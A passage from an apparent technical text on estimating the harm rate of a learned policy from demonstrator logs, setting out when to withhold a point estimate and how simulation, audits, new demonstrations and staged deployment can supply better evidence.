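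The classifier's overall accuracy can be misleading in the third step. In the running example, the best possible classifier is right 50.5% of the time, which looks like near-perfect overlap. Its accuracy is this low because only about 1% of the learner's episodes are distinctive, but these are the harmful ones. With 1,000 learner episodes, about five harmful ones would be in the training half, so the classifier might not learn to recognise them. The procedure therefore also counts episodes in the margin, whatever score the classifier gives them.

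### When to refuse a point estimate

An engineer should publish no single figure for the learner's harm rate if any of these conditions holds:

- The log contains fewer than about 25 harmful episodes, or none of a kind the learner might cause.
- The weights for a copy of the demonstrator are not close to 1.
- The average weight for the learner differs from 1 by more than two standard errors, or its standard error is larger than the acceptable harm rate.
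- The ESS for harm is undefined or too small for the precision required, or $\hat k$ is above its threshold.
- The learner takes a safety-critical action in some kind of situation where the demonstrator never did.
- The upper confidence bound on the unsupported mass exceeds the acceptable harm rate.

The figure of 25 is a judgement about how much error is tolerable, and a higher-stakes decision could justify 100, for an error of about 10%. Fixing the rules before seeing the result matters more. Simha and colleagues reported the mortality of one of their rules to a tenth of a percentage point after finding that no discharges matched that rule.

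In the running example, the typical log fails the first condition. The engineer can still report that the log cannot determine the learner's harm rate. If the engineer has also measured how often the learner leaves well-covered states in 1,000 simulated episodes, the report can include the earlier upper bound of about 0.022.

An engineer must meet these conditions to claim that a learner is safe, but can show that it is dangerous with much less complete evidence. If reliable data from well-covered states show more harm than is acceptable, the engineer can reject the learner without knowing what it does in other states. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, the sensible default is to keep the existing system, as the cautious best-of-N rule does.

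### Replacing reweighting with new evidence

A refusal usually means that the engineer has to collect different data, and the best source depends on what is missing.

For language models that only write text, the answer is usually to generate new responses. Landesberg and Narayan note that generation is cheap and reliable grading is expensive. Scoring new responses with their calibrated judge ranked pairs of policies correctly 94% of the time on average, and adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimator did not improve that accuracy.

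Their check on the judge would need to be stricter for rare harms. Suppose 1% of a learner's responses are harmful and the judge misses every one. If harm counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the judge's average error is just 0.01. A random audit of 250 responses would contain two or three harmful ones on average, and none about 8% of the time. The engineer should choose responses for auditing partly by how likely they are to be harmful, and record the selection probabilities so that the audit still gives an unbiased rate. An agent with access to real email or payment accounts also needs to be tested in an isolated copy of its environment, because harmful actions on the real accounts have consequences even during a test.

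New demonstrations help when the demonstrator can reach the missing states safely. For example, a driver can demonstrate recovering from a skid on a closed track, which may improve both the learner and the comparison between its states and the driver's. More ordinary driving would add very little. Demonstrations also cannot show how often the learner will skid, so they don't replace testing the learner.

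Simulation is the better choice when the demonstrator cannot or should not enter $B$ and the relevant physics is understood well enough to model. The engineer should first check that the simulator reproduces the logged frequency of near misses. Passing this check supports the simulator's model of how the system approaches $B$, but its model of what happens inside $B$ needs separate evidence, such as crash tests.

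Some questions can be answered only by testing in the real environment. No simulator reliably predicts how a patient will respond to an untested combination of drugs. Rhee recommends prospective trials for the groups of stroke patients in whom treatment seems to matter most. For a robot or a vehicle, the equivalent is *staged deployment*, which starts with few units, easy conditions and close supervision, and expands only after a set number of episodes without incident.

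Showing that a harm rate is below 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent episodes without harm. The running example's learner would have almost no chance of completing them, since it causes its first harm after 100 episodes on average. Stopping the trial at the first harm would limit the damage to one harmful episode, which may be acceptable for a dented bumper but not for a death. Where even one harm would be unacceptable, a supervisor has to be able to intervene in time, and every intervention should count as a harm unless there is good evidence that the learner would have recovered without it. If nobody could intervene in time, the engineer should not deploy the learner in situations that could lead to $B$ until evidence from simulation or physical tests is strong enough to justify it.
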